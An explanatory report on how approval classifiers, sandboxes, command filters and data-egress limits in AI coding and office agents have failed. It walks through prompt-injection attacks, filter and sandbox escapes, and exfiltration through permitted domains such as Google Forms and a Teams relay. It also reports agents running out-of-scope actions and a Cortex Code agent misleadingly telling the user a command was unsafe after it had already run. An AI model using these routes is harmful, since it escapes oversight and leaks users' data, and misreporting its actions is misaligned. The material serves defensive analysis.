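Even a checker that reads the whole conversation may be unable to predict what a command will do. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, give the example of a build command that removes temporary files in one project and the source code in another, because each project's own files determine the command's effect.

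Researchers built 102 tasks with harm hidden inside a tool that the user had asked the agent to run. With auto mode on, 62.7% of the tasks ended in harm. The researchers used GLM-5.3-Flash as the agent and an OpenAI model as the classifier, so the shipped product's rate may differ. But the limitation would affect any model that judges only the text of a command, because the harm is inside the tool.

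Wu and colleagues' alternative, Caper, runs the command before deciding whether to approve it. It first saves a snapshot of the workspace and disconnects the network. After the run, it gives the approving model a short report of what changed, and restores the snapshot if the model rejects the command. When Caper replaced the built-in classifier in the same Claude Code set-up, the share of tasks that ended in harm fell to 6.9%. It blocked the command in 2.0% of matching tasks where the tool was harmless.

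Restoring a snapshot can't recall a sent message or reverse a change on a remote server. Caper therefore suits local work better than tasks that depend on outside services. A hostile tool might also detect the test run and postpone the damage, a case the benchmark didn't include.

### Apollo's attacks and the change of default

Before making auto mode the default, Anthropic hired Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, to attack it for two weeks. Apollo inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and gave Anthropic a set of the successful ones. Anthropic strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more context, such as whether a code repository was public. Apollo then tested it again, partly on attacks Anthropic had never seen.

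The share of attacks that auto mode missed fell from 12% to 7%. This figure includes attacks Anthropic had used to improve the classifier, so the result for the new attacks alone is more informative. The updated classifier caught about half of the new attacks it had previously missed, so the improvement wasn't limited to the examples Apollo had shared. But it also missed about 2% of the new attacks it had previously caught. Anthropic cautions that the 7% doesn't apply to ordinary use, where the actions are much less malicious.

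According to *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic launched auto mode on 24 March as a research preview that Team users could turn on, and recommended using it in isolated environments. The feature became generally available on 10 July. From 14 August, less than five months after the launch, new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans started in auto mode by default. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that most of its other Claude apps would follow on those plans.

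Anthropic's documentation shows that by November auto mode was the default for interactive terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan. Organisations that use the configuration for HIPAA, the American health privacy law, still start in Manual mode. So do runs that a script or another program launches, where Claude Code refuses any action that needs approval unless the developer has arranged for it.

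In March Anthropic had described auto mode as a substantial improvement for people who skip permission checks but "arguably a regression" for those who review every action carefully. The new default applied to both groups, except for users who had chosen their own default. Careful reviewers had little reason to choose Manual mode when it was already the default. Users whose setting changed saw a notice and could switch back to Manual.

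The tester study is the best argument for the change, because it suggests that careful reviewers are rare. The argument is weaker for people who work on live systems, where a single mistaken approval can do serious damage and the user often knows limits that the classifier doesn't. Anthropic doesn't treat auto mode as a security boundary, and still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

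The shipped version also differs from the one Anthropic measured in March. The classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 then and now runs on Sonnet 5 by default. In March the rules blocked the agent from pushing code directly to a project's main branch, but by November they allowed it, subject to a check of the contents. Repeated blocks used to end an unattended run, but now the agent continues without the blocked action.

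Other changes made auto mode stricter. By August the classifier could see whether a project contained unsaved work before the agent discarded any, and it was designed never to approve certain kinds of actions, including exfiltration. The August post didn't include a new result for the 52 overeager actions, so the effect of these changes on the 17% figure is unclear.

Such changes are hard for outsiders to follow. For *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, Soldani (2026) checked Claude Code's documentation in August and again on 12 November. In less than three months, Anthropic had added 41 pages and removed 29.

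### Auto-review in Codex

OpenAI released its counterpart, Auto-review, in April 2026. Codex normally works inside a sandbox, where it can edit the project and run local commands without asking. It needs approval only to act outside the sandbox, for example to use the network or change files elsewhere. Auto-review sends these approval requests to a second agent.

Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and needed no review. The reviewer approved 713 of the remaining 720 and denied seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three. A person would therefore have seen three prompts instead of 720.

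OpenAI made the opposite choice from Anthropic about what the reviewer can read. According to the documentation page *Auto-review*, OpenAI's reviewer sees tool outputs and the agent's visible messages, but not the agent's hidden reasoning, and it can look up missing facts. This access should help the reviewer find out who owns a job, but it also exposes the reviewer to whatever a hostile web page or file contains.

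In OpenAI's tests, the reviewer denied 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions, a false-negative rate of 9.7%. It denied 99.3% of actions caused by prompt injection in three categories, such as stealing passwords. The denial rate fell to 90.2% when OpenAI included other categories, such as deleting data, although the company considered most of the additional misses too minor to block. These figures aren't directly comparable with Anthropic's 17%, which comes from real sessions.

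Yang and colleagues found that Codex also approved out-of-scope actions because its reviewer didn't always block those it judged poorly authorised. The reviewer rates how well the user has authorised an action and how risky the action is. Once the requests stated the scope, it gave low authorisation ratings to 76 of the 84 out-of-scope actions. It blocked all 46 of those that it rated high-risk, but approved 16 of the 30 that it rated medium-risk, usually because the damage seemed limited or reversible.

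OpenAI has been slower to turn on its reviewer, Auto-review, by default. Trębacz and colleagues call Auto-review "a safer default", but in May 2026 the documentation still listed the user as the default reviewer. In September, ChatGPT desktop users had to enable Auto-review in the settings and then select it. OpenAI recommended starting with ordinary approval prompts for most tasks.

This doesn't necessarily leave Codex users with less protection. The sandbox limits what the agent can do without approval and reduces the number of prompts, so fatigue may be less of a problem. But Auto-review, like the user, reviews only requests to cross the sandbox boundary, so neither reviews the action if the agent deletes the wrong file inside the project.

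### Approval in browser agents

Browser agents can't ask for approval of every action, since even a simple purchase may take dozens of clicks. ChatGPT Agent instead asks before sensitive steps, such as completing a purchase. People may read these prompts more carefully because they are rare and easy to understand. The 39% rejection rate for Claude's plans gives some support for this, but it comes from a coding agent.

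The weakness of asking for approval only at high-risk steps is that someone has to decide in advance which steps those are. On a web page, the same kind of click can open a photo, publish a comment or accept a contract. If the browser doesn't flag a consequential click, the user never sees a prompt.

Automated reviewers now make some of these decisions too. In Codex, Auto-review can decide whether the agent may visit a new website, while requests to control other applications still go to the user. When Claude Code operates Chrome in auto mode, its classifier allows visits to addresses the user has named. By default, it blocks browser actions that could send page contents or login details to another site.

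Neither rule protects against a misleading listing on an approved site. A confirmation at the payment step gives the user a last chance to notice one, provided the prompt shows the seller, item and price.

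## Sandboxes and command filters

People and classifiers both approve commands they should have stopped, so many coding agents also use sandboxes or command filters. A sandbox lets a command run but restricts the files and networks it can reach. A command filter compares the text of a command with a list of safe or forbidden patterns to determine whether it can run without the user's approval. Sandboxes have worked much better than filters, but several vendors leave them off by default.

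### What a sandbox does

A command run by an agent normally has the same access as the user, which may include saved passwords, cloud credentials and every file in the home folder. In a typical sandbox, the command can change files only in the project folder and connect only to approved sites. The operating system enforces these limits while the command runs, regardless of how the command is worded, and applies them to any program the command starts.

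Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025), which introduced Claude Code's sandbox, argues that a sandbox needs both file and network limits. A hijacked agent with no network limits could send out any private file it can read. If only its network access were limited, it could escape the sandbox and regain that access, for instance by changing a file that another program later runs.

A sandbox can also help when an attacker fools the user instead of the agent. In a February 2026 exercise, an Anthropic researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine setup instructions. One step was to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address, which Claude did in 24 of 25 runs. The instruction came from the user, so a classifier had nothing unusual to detect. Anthropic concluded that only limits on file access and outgoing traffic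 would have stopped the attack.

Anthropic uses stronger isolation in Claude Cowork, its agent for office work, because most Cowork users can't judge whether a shell command is safe. Cowork runs code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system, and gives it access only to folders the user has chosen. At first the whole agent ran inside the virtual machine, so Cowork became unusable whenever the machine failed to start. Anthropic then moved the agent outside and kept only code execution inside. Companies also found that their security software couldn't monitor activity in the virtual machine.

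### Why command filters fail

Coding agents send their commands to a shell, the program that interprets and runs them. Before running a command, the shell removes some punctuation, replaces variables with their stored values, and runs any smaller commands nested inside it. A filter that checks the original text therefore checks something different from what the shell will run.

An attacker can write the same command in many ways, so even a long list of forbidden patterns can miss some of them. Lists of safe commands can also fail, because many everyday programs are harmless with some options and destructive with others. A filter that checks only the program's name can approve a command that deletes files.

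### The GuardFall survey

Adversa AI, the company behind AIRQ, published *GuardFall* on 30 June 2026. It examined 11 popular open-source agents. The researchers extracted the filter code from each agent that had a command filter and tested it with commands disguised or rephrased in up to five general ways. They then attacked the working programs, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the model, by planting instructions in project files and tool results.

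They found a way to run destructive commands on the user's computer in ten of the 11 agents. SC Media's *Shell injection flaw found in 10 of 11 open-source AI agents* (2026) described this as a flaw that bypasses command filters, but only five of the ten had a filter that failed:

| Design | Agents | What the tests found |
|---|---|---|
| Filter that checks the raw text | Hermes, opencode, Goose | opencode's filter missed 16 of 16 test commands and Goose's missed 22 of 23; Hermes's failed against all five kinds of disguise |
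| Filter that first splits the command into words, as the shell does | Cline (optional filter), Roo-Code | Missed 2 of 13 and 4 of 18 |
| No filter by default; the user approves commands | Aider, Plandex, Open Interpreter | No protection once commands run automatically |
| Container, an isolated environment that can be thrown away | OpenHands, SWE-agent | Protected the computer until the user chose to run without it |

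The "10 of 11" figure therefore combines broken safeguards with working ones that a user had switched off. In one test, SWE-agent ran a highly destructive command inside its container, and a marker file on the real computer was unchanged. That result is evidence for sandboxes, although SWE-agent counts as one of the ten failures.

The attacks also worked only if the model issued the harmful command and the agent was running commands automatically or without its container. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reliably refused direct requests but often complied when the same command appeared to be part of routine project work. Automatic approval is common in build pipelines, which test each code change with nobody present to approve commands. In Aider's case, a downloaded project could include a settings file that made the agent run a command after the first edit the user accepted.

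Continue was the one agent whose filter the researchers considered sound. It checks a command in five steps:

1. It splits the command into words in the same way as the shell, which defeats disguises based on punctuation.
2. If the command contains a variable, it asks the user instead of guessing the value.
3. It checks nested commands separately, and never treats the whole command as safer than its parts.
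4. It asks the user if the command passes text to a program that would run it as code.
5. It blocks a list of especially destructive commands, whatever permissions the user has set.

This filter let none of the 21 disguised commands through without requiring approval. When the researchers attacked the working program in its default mode, Continue blocked or required approval for all 24 harmful commands.

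Much of this protection still depends on the user. When the researchers turned on automatic approval in Continue's command-line version, the filter blocked only six of the 24 commands, and the other 18 ran or would have run. Continue also asks for approval of many harmless commands, because they too can contain variables and nested commands. Adversa AI acknowledges that these extra prompts lead people to turn on automatic approval. The filter also misses some commands nested inside quoted text and many destructive options of everyday programs.

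Adversa AI estimates that an experienced engineer could rebuild Continue's filter in two days. The result would be a large improvement over filters that check raw text. The survey did not cover closed-source agents such as Claude Code and Cursor, so its counts don't measure how common these failures are in commercial products.

### The flaw in Snowflake's Cortex Code

Cortex Code, a commercial coding agent, had a similar flaw earlier in the year. Snowflake, which hosts databases for businesses, released it on 2 February 2026. According to Snowflake's *Security best practices for CoCo CLI*, the agent sorts commands into five risk levels. It runs commands at the lowest level, such as those that list files, without approval, and generally asks the user before running riskier ones.

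Three days after the release, the security company PromptArmor reported a way around this system. Its report, *Snowflake Cortex AI Escapes Sandbox and Executes Malware*, explains that the filter split each command into parts and checked them against its safe list, but skipped commands inside one kind of nested expression. A command that began with a safe program could therefore run an unsafe one without prompting the user.

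The sandbox should still have contained the unsafe command. But Cortex Code let the agent ask to run a command outside the sandbox, for legitimate work that needed more access. The user was supposed to decide, but the faulty filter controlled whether the prompt appeared, so one mistake defeated both safeguards. Users could have prevented the escape by disabling these requests, but the feature was on by default.

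PromptArmor planted instructions in a project's documentation and got the agent to run a malicious program, which used the user's saved login to copy and then delete database tables. The attack worked about half the time. In one run, a secondary agent ran the command. The main agent then told the user only that it had found a malicious command and advised against running it, so the user would have had no reason to suspect that the command had already run.

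Snowflake released a fix on 28 February, and both Snowflake and PromptArmor disclosed the flaw on 16 March. Snowflake's advisory, *CVE-2026-6442*, attributes the flaw to improper validation of commands, which allowed later commands to run outside the sandbox. The fix installs automatically when the user restarts the program. Snowflake treated the failure as a vulnerability it had to fix, so it accepted the safeguard as a security boundary.

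Claude Code has a similar exception. When a command fails in the sandbox, the agent may retry it outside. In Manual mode, the user normally decides whether to allow the retry, and in auto mode the classifier does. But according to Anthropic's documentation, a rule that lets a command run without a prompt also approves the retry. Such rules are common, so turning on the sandbox may not confine the commands they cover unless the user also disables retries.

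### Flaws in sandboxes

In July 2026, researchers at Pillar Security disclosed sandbox escapes in Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI and Antigravity, Google's coding environment. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) explains that in almost every case, the agent wrote a file that a trusted program outside the sandbox later ran or loaded, rather than breaking the sandbox itself.

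This route is hard to close because a coding agent has to write files to be useful, and editors and build tools routinely run files they find in a project. Codex blocks part of it by making a few sensitive folders in the project read-only, including those that hold Codex's settings and the project's version history.

Most of the vendors issued fixes. The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them* reports that Cursor patched a flaw that let a project's configuration run commands outside the sandbox. OpenAI fixed a command filter in Codex that wrongly treated a version-control command as safe. Google accepted two findings in Antigravity as valid but considered them hard to exploit and did not patch them.

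Anthropic found similar weaknesses around its own sandboxes. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, it received three reports of ways a downloaded project could run code in Claude Code before the user had agreed to trust the folder. In the simplest case, Claude Code read the project's settings at startup and ran a command they contained. Claude Code now processes those settings only after the user agrees.

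Anthropic reports that the established isolation software in its products has been dependable, but a network proxy it wrote itself failed. Pillar's findings and the Cortex flaw fit this pattern. Attackers mostly got around the limits through exceptions and trusted programs, so a vendor can fix many of these flaws without replacing the sandbox.

### What each product does by default

The Index found a documented sandbox for nine of its 30 agents, but documentation of a sandbox doesn't mean that it is on. The main coding agents differ considerably:

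| Product | Sandbox for commands by default | Important limits |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Off | Covers only shell commands; unavailable on Windows without a Linux layer |
| Codex | On, with no network access | Users can choose full access, which removes the sandbox |
| Cursor | On | Needs a Linux layer on Windows and a recent system on Linux |
| Antigravity | Off | Available only on macOS |

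The vendors don't date these documentation pages, so the defaults may have changed. Claude Code's page mentions version 2.1.285, which falls between the two versions Soldani checked the documentation against, 2.1.246 on 26 August and 2.1.322 on 12 November. The page is therefore no older than late August 2026. The information on Antigravity is less certain because it comes from a passage of Google's documentation quoted by the blogger DeepakNess, in which Google warned that the default might change.

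Even when turned on, Claude Code's sandbox doesn't cover the agent's built-in tools for reading and editing files, which follow separate permission rules, or add-on servers installed on the user's computer. If the sandbox can't start, Claude Code by default runs commands without it. A user who wants a firm boundary around shell commands therefore has to turn on the sandbox, disable retries outside it, and set Claude Code to exit if the sandbox is unavailable.

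Codex starts with much tighter limits. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* says the agent works without network access by default in the local and cloud versions. The cloud version also runs in containers on OpenAI's servers and removes stored secrets before the agent starts work. OpenAI's own staff can't choose full access, because the configuration in OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* permits only the sandboxed modes.

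Cursor's *Terminal* describes a similar default, in which commands run automatically but can't access unauthorised files or networks. Other products' sandboxes cover less. The default macOS profile described in Google's *Sandboxing in Gemini CLI* restricts where commands can write but leaves the network open, so a hijacked agent could still send out whatever it can read. Anthropic described this danger in 2025. Zed, a code editor with a built-in agent, sandboxes only the terminal and a tool for fetching web content.

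### Why sandboxes remain optional

Sandboxing can make an agent more convenient, because the agent doesn't need to ask about actions the sandbox already limits. Anthropic reports that its sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84%. Fewer prompts should also reduce approval fatigue, but the figure doesn't measure how many attacks the sandbox stops.

Anthropic released the sandbox in October 2025, and it was still off by default in documentation from late August 2026 or later. Auto mode became the default less than five months after its launch. Anthropic's explanation, from March 2026, is that sandboxing is "safe but high-maintenance" because each new capability needs configuring, and anything that requires the network or the rest of the computer breaks the isolation. With a classifier, the user can add a new tool without listing every folder and site it needs.

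According to the documentation, users have to give some development tools access to extra folders, and other tools don't work in the sandbox at all. On recent versions of Ubuntu, a common form of Linux, users have to change the default security policy before the sandbox will start.

Antigravity's users had similar problems. DeepakNess turned the sandbox off because it kept prompting for the same command to repair file ownership. *Sandboxed terminal looses ability to use venv/node_modules (or anything in .gitignore)*, a post on Google's forum, reports that the sandbox blocked the installed packages a project needed to run. It denied access to every file the project excluded from version control, and developers exclude ordinary packages as well as secrets this way.

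*Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) measured how restrictions affect coding agents' work by running 12 models on 89 tasks, three times each, with different levels of restriction. The strictest level limited file access, network access and administrator rights. Under it, every model completed fewer tasks at a higher average cost. Claude Sonnet 5's success rate fell the most, by 18.3 percentage points. Grok 4.5's fell by only 7.1 points, but its cost rose by 167.3% as it worked around the restrictions. Seven of the tasks became impossible.

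An ordinary product sandbox would probably lower an agent's success rate less than the one in this experiment did. GPT-5.6 Luna's success rate fell by 18 points in total, but 15.3 of those points were lost when the researchers removed only its administrator rights, before they restricted files or the network. Many developers already run their agents without those rights. The researchers also gave the agents no warning of the limits and no way to request an exception. By contrast, Claude Code shows the agent which site the sandbox blocked, and Codex can request wider access.

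The vendors of Codex and Cursor turn on a sandbox by default and still sell useful coding agents, so maintenance can't fully explain why Claude Code's sandbox remains off by default. Anthropic may also not want to break set-ups that already work, since a user whose build fails might disable the sandbox permanently. Anthropic could reduce that risk by turning the sandbox on only for new projects, or by letting the agent suggest the exceptions a project needs and asking the user to approve them once.

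## Limits on where an agent can send data

A sandbox can work as intended and still let private data out. *Inside the lethal trifecta*, McKerchar's article for the security company Sophos, describes an agent that needs passwords to do its job and also has internet access. The sandbox keeps the agent away from the rest of the computer, but it can't stop the agent from leaking those passwords. Many vendors therefore also restrict where an agent can send data. These restrictions have failed repeatedly, often because they allowed a destination that could store the data or pass it on.

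### Three conditions for a leak

An agent can leak private data to an attacker if it can access the data, reads content the attacker can influence, and can send data out. Willison calls this combination the lethal trifecta. The attacker puts instructions in the content, and the agent follows them and sends the data to the attacker. The theft fails if any of the three conditions is missing.

Most useful agents need access to private data and outside content. An email assistant needs both, but it rarely needs to contact an unfamiliar website to summarise an inbox. Willison considers the ability to send data out by far the easiest of the three capabilities to restrict without making an agent much less useful.

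McKerchar is less optimistic. Comprehensive limits on outgoing data could eliminate the risk, but an agent that does research or tries new services can't work with a short list of approved sites, and someone has to update the list for every new service. Willison's view fits an inbox assistant better, and McKerchar's fits a browser agent.

Another reason to restrict the channel is that detectors will miss some injections (Microsoft, 2025). Microsoft therefore tries to design its products so that a successful injection does no harm, much as protections in conventional software keep a memory bug from becoming a working attack. It calls blocking a known outward channel a deterministic defence, meaning one that guarantees a particular attack will fail.

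### Domain lists, link rules and image blocking

A web address can contain extra text, which is sent to the server when the address is requested, so loading an image can send data to an outsider. Microsoft lists several ways for data to leave an assistant: images that the browser loads automatically, links that the user clicks, and tools that write to places an outsider can read. It also describes covert channels, in which an outsider learns something by observing whether the agent used a tool.

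The most common limit is a list of permitted domains. The software blocks requests to any other domain. An assistant that runs in a web page can have a content security policy, which lists the domains from which the browser may load images and other material. An agent that runs code needs a similar list for its network connections.

A link rule controls which addresses the agent may open or show to the user. Claude's web-fetch tool, for example, opens only addresses that the user typed or that Claude's search tool returned. Claude can't compose its own address, so it can't put private data in one. Other products remove outside links from the assistant's answers.

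Vendors can also block remote images, which are more dangerous than links because they can leak data as soon as the answer appears, without anyone clicking.

### EchoLeak

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software. An outsider could steal a company's internal data by emailing an employee, who didn't have to click on anything. The theft happened if the employee later asked Copilot a question and Copilot retrieved the email while looking for the answer.

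The researchers named the flaw EchoLeak and reported it privately. Microsoft deployed a fix in May and published the vulnerability as CVE-2025-32711 on 11 June. Microsoft's advisory, reproduced in exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), describes the flaw as fully mitigated and reports no exploitation. Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers, so customers had nothing to install.

Microsoft scored the flaw at 9.3 out of 10 for severity, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, according to the vulnerability database GCVE (2025). Microsoft's score is higher because the company judged that the attack could affect systems beyond the vulnerable component and could alter some data.

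The advisory describes the flaw in a single sentence and doesn't explain which safeguards failed. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, reconstruct this from Aim Security's disclosure and other public material. They didn't reproduce the attack, so their account of Microsoft's private filters is partly inference. By that account, the attack had to get past three safeguards:

- An injection detector scanned incoming content. It missed the email, which read like an ordinary business request to a human recipient.
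- A filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers. It recognised the usual way of writing a link but missed an equivalent one.
- A content security policy stopped the browser from loading images from unapproved domains. But the list of approved domains included a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch outside addresses on request, so the service could relay the data.

Layered safeguards add the most protection when their failures are unrelated, but the link filter and the content security policy each had a permanent gap, and an attacker could look for the gaps one at a time. A deterministic defence applies the same rule every time, so anyone who finds a mistake in the rule can exploit it every time.

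With the third safeguard, one component undid the protection another provided. The browser correctly blocked requests to unapproved domains, and the Teams service correctly fetched an address. The combination caused the leak, and neither could detect that combination by itself.

None of the three safeguards dealt with the underlying problem, which was that a stranger's email could influence an answer based on internal files. Reddy and Gujral argue that EchoLeak would have been impossible if Copilot never used email from unknown outside senders to answer questions about internal projects. They suggest using only internal sources by default and including outside ones when the user asks. But an employee who asked how a project was going might then get an answer that left out the supplier's latest message.

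Reddy and Gujral's paper argues in its text that this restriction would stop the automatic leak, but one of its tables lists the restriction as failing to do so. The argument in the text is more convincing, since Copilot can't follow instructions in an email it never reads. Reddy and Gujral ran no experiments, so the table is only their estimate of how each remedy would perform.

Microsoft has reportedly since changed Copilot to strip embedded images and more kinds of links from incoming outside content, and added options to restrict Copilot's use of outside communications. The filtering closes the route that Aim Security found, and the restrictions could also protect against undiscovered routes.

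### Permitted destinations that store or relay data

The same kind of gap appeared in at least four other products or tools in 2026. In each case, the vendor had limited where data could go but had allowed something an attacker could use to send data out.

Superhuman, an email application with an AI assistant, had a content security policy that blocked requests to unapproved domains. As PromptArmor's *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails* explains, the policy allowed the Google domain that hosts documents and online forms. Anyone can create a Google form and read the responses. A planted email could therefore make the assistant submit the contents of dozens of other messages, including financial, legal and medical ones, to an attacker's form. The flaw became public in January 2026. According to Willison, Superhuman treated it as a high-priority incident and issued a fix.

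OpenAI had a similar problem a few months later. PromptArmor's *Codex for Everything Exfiltrates Connected Data* describes how Codex leaked data, also through an image and a Google form, when a user asked it to sort email. PromptArmor reported the flaw on 21 April 2026, and OpenAI fixed it.

PromptArmor also found a gap in Claude Cowork just after Anthropic released it in January. By default, Cowork could connect only to a list of domains that included Anthropic's service for developers, which lets customers upload files to their accounts. The service accepted uploads to any customer's account, so an attacker could have Cowork send the user's files to an account the attacker controlled. Anthropic had good reason to trust its own domain, but allowing connections to it did not limit who could read the uploaded files.

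Microsoft Copilot Cowork, an agent for office work, could send email to its user's own inbox without asking for approval. Even these emails could leak data to an attacker, because they could contain outside images that sent data out when the user opened the message and the images loaded. The leaked data could include OneDrive links that let anyone who had them download the user's files without logging in. Willison wrote about this flaw in May 2026. His posts on the Claude Cowork and Copilot Cowork flaws don't mention a fix for either.

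Willison had admired the link rule in Claude's web-fetch tool, but in July 2026 he described a gap that Ayush Paul had found in it. The tool would also open links on pages it had already fetched, so an attacker's page could offer Claude a selection of links, and the site's owner could learn something from which ones Claude opened. The link rule didn't block this because Claude never had to compose an address. Paul extracted the user's name, home city and employer, which Claude remembered from earlier conversations.

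Anthropic closed this gap by no longer letting the tool follow links from pages it had fetched. The company said it paid no bounty because it had already found the problem itself. Browsing with Claude is now less convenient, because each address has to come from the user or the search tool.

| Product or tool | Safeguard | Gap | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman | List of permitted domains | A permitted domain hosted forms that anyone could create | Superhuman issued a fix |
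| Claude Cowork | List of permitted domains | A permitted service accepted uploads to other people's accounts | None mentioned by Willison |
| Copilot Cowork | Approval for email, except to the user | Messages to the user could load outside images | None mentioned by Willison |
| Claude's web-fetch tool | Only addresses from the user or search | The tool also followed links on fetched pages | Anthropic removed that ability |

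### Why approved domains are hard to choose

A domain name identifies the organisation that runs a server, but not everyone who can read the data stored there. Many of the services that office workers use most let strangers create forms, share files or open accounts. Blocking all of these services makes the agent much less useful, but if a vendor allows them, a list of allowed domains may protect very little.

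A vendor can write narrower rules. For example, Anthropic could have let Cowork upload files only to the user's own account. McKerchar similarly suggests recording which services each password or other secret belongs to and blocking any attempt to send it elsewhere. This would protect the recorded secrets, but not a confidential email or a medical record.

McKerchar also describes a stricter design in which the agent can't write network requests at all. It chooses from a fixed set of operations, such as listing a firewall's rules, and a separate program builds the request, adds the password and returns the result. This prevents the agent from redirecting the request to a new address, but it also means the agent can't use a service until someone has defined the operations it needs. McKerchar found no single project that fully implements this design.

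Vendors have known about these leaks for years. By the end of 2025, Willison's blog had 41 posts about attacks that steal data through AI assistants. Microsoft wrote in July 2025 that when someone reports such a flaw, it looks for ways to protect against the whole class of flaws. For example, after the researcher Johann Rehberger reported a leak through images, Microsoft blocked that channel and took similar steps against certain untrusted links.

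The Copilot Cowork flaw suggests that protections in one product don't automatically carry over to the next, even at the same company. trackr.live's *The Model Writes the URL That Leaks Your Data* describes another Copilot leak, in which an approved Bing service fetched an outside address, much as the Teams service did in EchoLeak. This account is less well documented than the other cases, but if it is accurate, Microsoft fixed one relay and left another on the approved list.

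PromptArmor's *Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data* shows how an instruction planted on a web page could make Google's Antigravity agent use its built-in browser to send out passwords and private code. According to PromptArmor, Google chose to include a disclaimer about such risks. A disclaimer may persuade some people to keep sensitive projects away from the agent, but it doesn't restrict where the agent can send data.

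### OpenAI's Lockdown Mode

OpenAI offers a much stricter set of limits as an optional setting. It announced Lockdown Mode in February 2026 for organisations such as large businesses, hospitals and schools, and began extending it to personal accounts in June. Help Net Security's *OpenAI is locking down parts of ChatGPT to reduce data theft risks* notes that this included free accounts. OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, a help page from early December, describes its effects:

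| Feature | With Lockdown Mode on |
|---|---|
| Web browsing | Stored copies of pages only |
| Images | ChatGPT may not show them in ordinary answers and can't retrieve them from the web |
| Deep research and agent mode | Off |
| Code written in Canvas, ChatGPT's editing workspace | No network access |
| File downloads for data analysis | Off, but users can still upload files |
| Apps on personal and small business accounts | No live access or changes that conflict with the mode's protections |
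| Apps in workspaces that an administrator manages | The administrator chooses which to allow |
| Codex | No change to its network access |

When ChatGPT browses stored copies of web pages, OpenAI doesn't have to choose which domains are safe. The pages come from OpenAI's own systems, so no live request leaves its network and an attacker's server receives nothing. However, search results may be out of date or missing. OpenAI turns off some features because it can't guarantee that they won't leak data.

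Lockdown Mode doesn't stop prompt injection itself. OpenAI warns that an instruction in a stored page or an uploaded file could still make ChatGPT give a wrong answer. Data could also leak through apps that remain enabled, combinations of features that OpenAI didn't foresee, or new techniques.

OpenAI advises administrators to consider who could see the result of an agent's action in an app. Even if they trust the app, it recommends that they not let the agent write anything unless they can confirm that an attacker couldn't see the result. Following this advice would have revealed the risk in Superhuman's use of Google Forms, where a trusted company ran the service but strangers could read the responses.

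Lockdown Mode also turns off agent mode and restricts apps, so ChatGPT can still answer questions about private documents but can do much less on the user's behalf. The setting is therefore only weak evidence that a vendor can protect a fully capable agent by restricting where it can send data. Codex, the OpenAI product most similar to the other sandboxed agents, isn't affected by the setting and relies on its own network restrictions.

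### Does the default need to be stricter?

Willison (2026) welcomed Lockdown Mode, partly because its limits don't depend on an AI system's judgement. But he inferred from its existence that ChatGPT's default settings don't robustly protect against a sufficiently determined attempt to steal data. OpenAI's chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, replied that the mode isn't meant for everyone, but that people at elevated risk because of their identity, their work or the data they handle would find the loss of features worthwhile.

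Stuckey's reply is compatible with Willison's inference, because Willison was describing how strong the default protection is and Stuckey was describing who needs something stronger. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) largely supports Willison, because it acknowledges that some network features carry risks that the industry's safeguards don't yet fully address. OpenAI also describes Lockdown Mode there as "not necessary for most users".

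Still, the existence of a stricter setting doesn't show how often the default fails. When Lockdown Mode is off, ChatGPT has other protections against leaks, including sandboxing and checks on web addresses. But Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) reports that the sandbox where ChatGPT runs code had an unintended path to the internet. The Hacker News (2026) reports that OpenAI fixed the flaw on 20 February 2026, a week after announcing Lockdown Mode, and that there is no evidence of malicious use. The flaw supports Willison's doubts about the default, although it was a mistake rather than a risk OpenAI had chosen to leave in place.

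The best argument for OpenAI's position is the lack of known harm. McKerchar, who takes the threat seriously, writes that the most prominent examples are still research demonstrations. If most people are unlikely to encounter a successful attack, it makes little sense to take live browsing, deep research and agent mode away from everyone.

But it's hard for users to know whether they are at elevated risk. An attacker can plant an instruction on a public web page and steal from anyone whose agent reads it. McKerchar cites an April 2026 Google study that found malicious injection attempts on public web pages rose 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. The percentage doesn't show how common such pages are, but it suggests that ordinary users can't rely on attackers ignoring them. Many people also have bank statements or medical records in their email.

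Willison is therefore right about the strength of the default, and OpenAI is probably right that most people wouldn't accept all of Lockdown Mode's restrictions. There are options in between, such as restricting live browsing only in chats that also use private data from a connected app. This wouldn't affect ordinary web searches, and it would protect users who had never heard of Lockdown Mode. But it would interrupt some legitimate tasks, such as comparing a private document with current information online.

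### Changes since June

Lockdown Mode was still optional in early December 2026. Users who have turned it on can turn it off for a single chat, which makes the setting more convenient but also easier to bypass. People who often need live browsing may turn it off habitually, much as users of coding agents approve commands without reading them.

TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment* reported in November that Check Point had found a way around Lockdown Mode through a feature that the mode's limits didn't fully cover. OpenAI patched the gap on its own servers. Like the other cases, this was a failure in the software around the model, so better model training wouldn't have fixed it.

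In February, OpenAI also introduced an "Elevated Risk" label for certain network features in ChatGPT, Codex and its Atlas browser. A developer who gives Codex internet access, for instance, sees the label beside an explanation of the risks. OpenAI plans to remove the label from a feature once its safeguards are good enough for general use, so the labels should give outsiders some idea of which risks the company considers unresolved.

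In July, Anthropic narrowed the default rule for its web-fetch tool, so users got the protection without having to find a setting, unlike with Lockdown Mode. This was easier for Anthropic because the restriction affected one way of browsing, while Lockdown Mode affects many of ChatGPT's main features.

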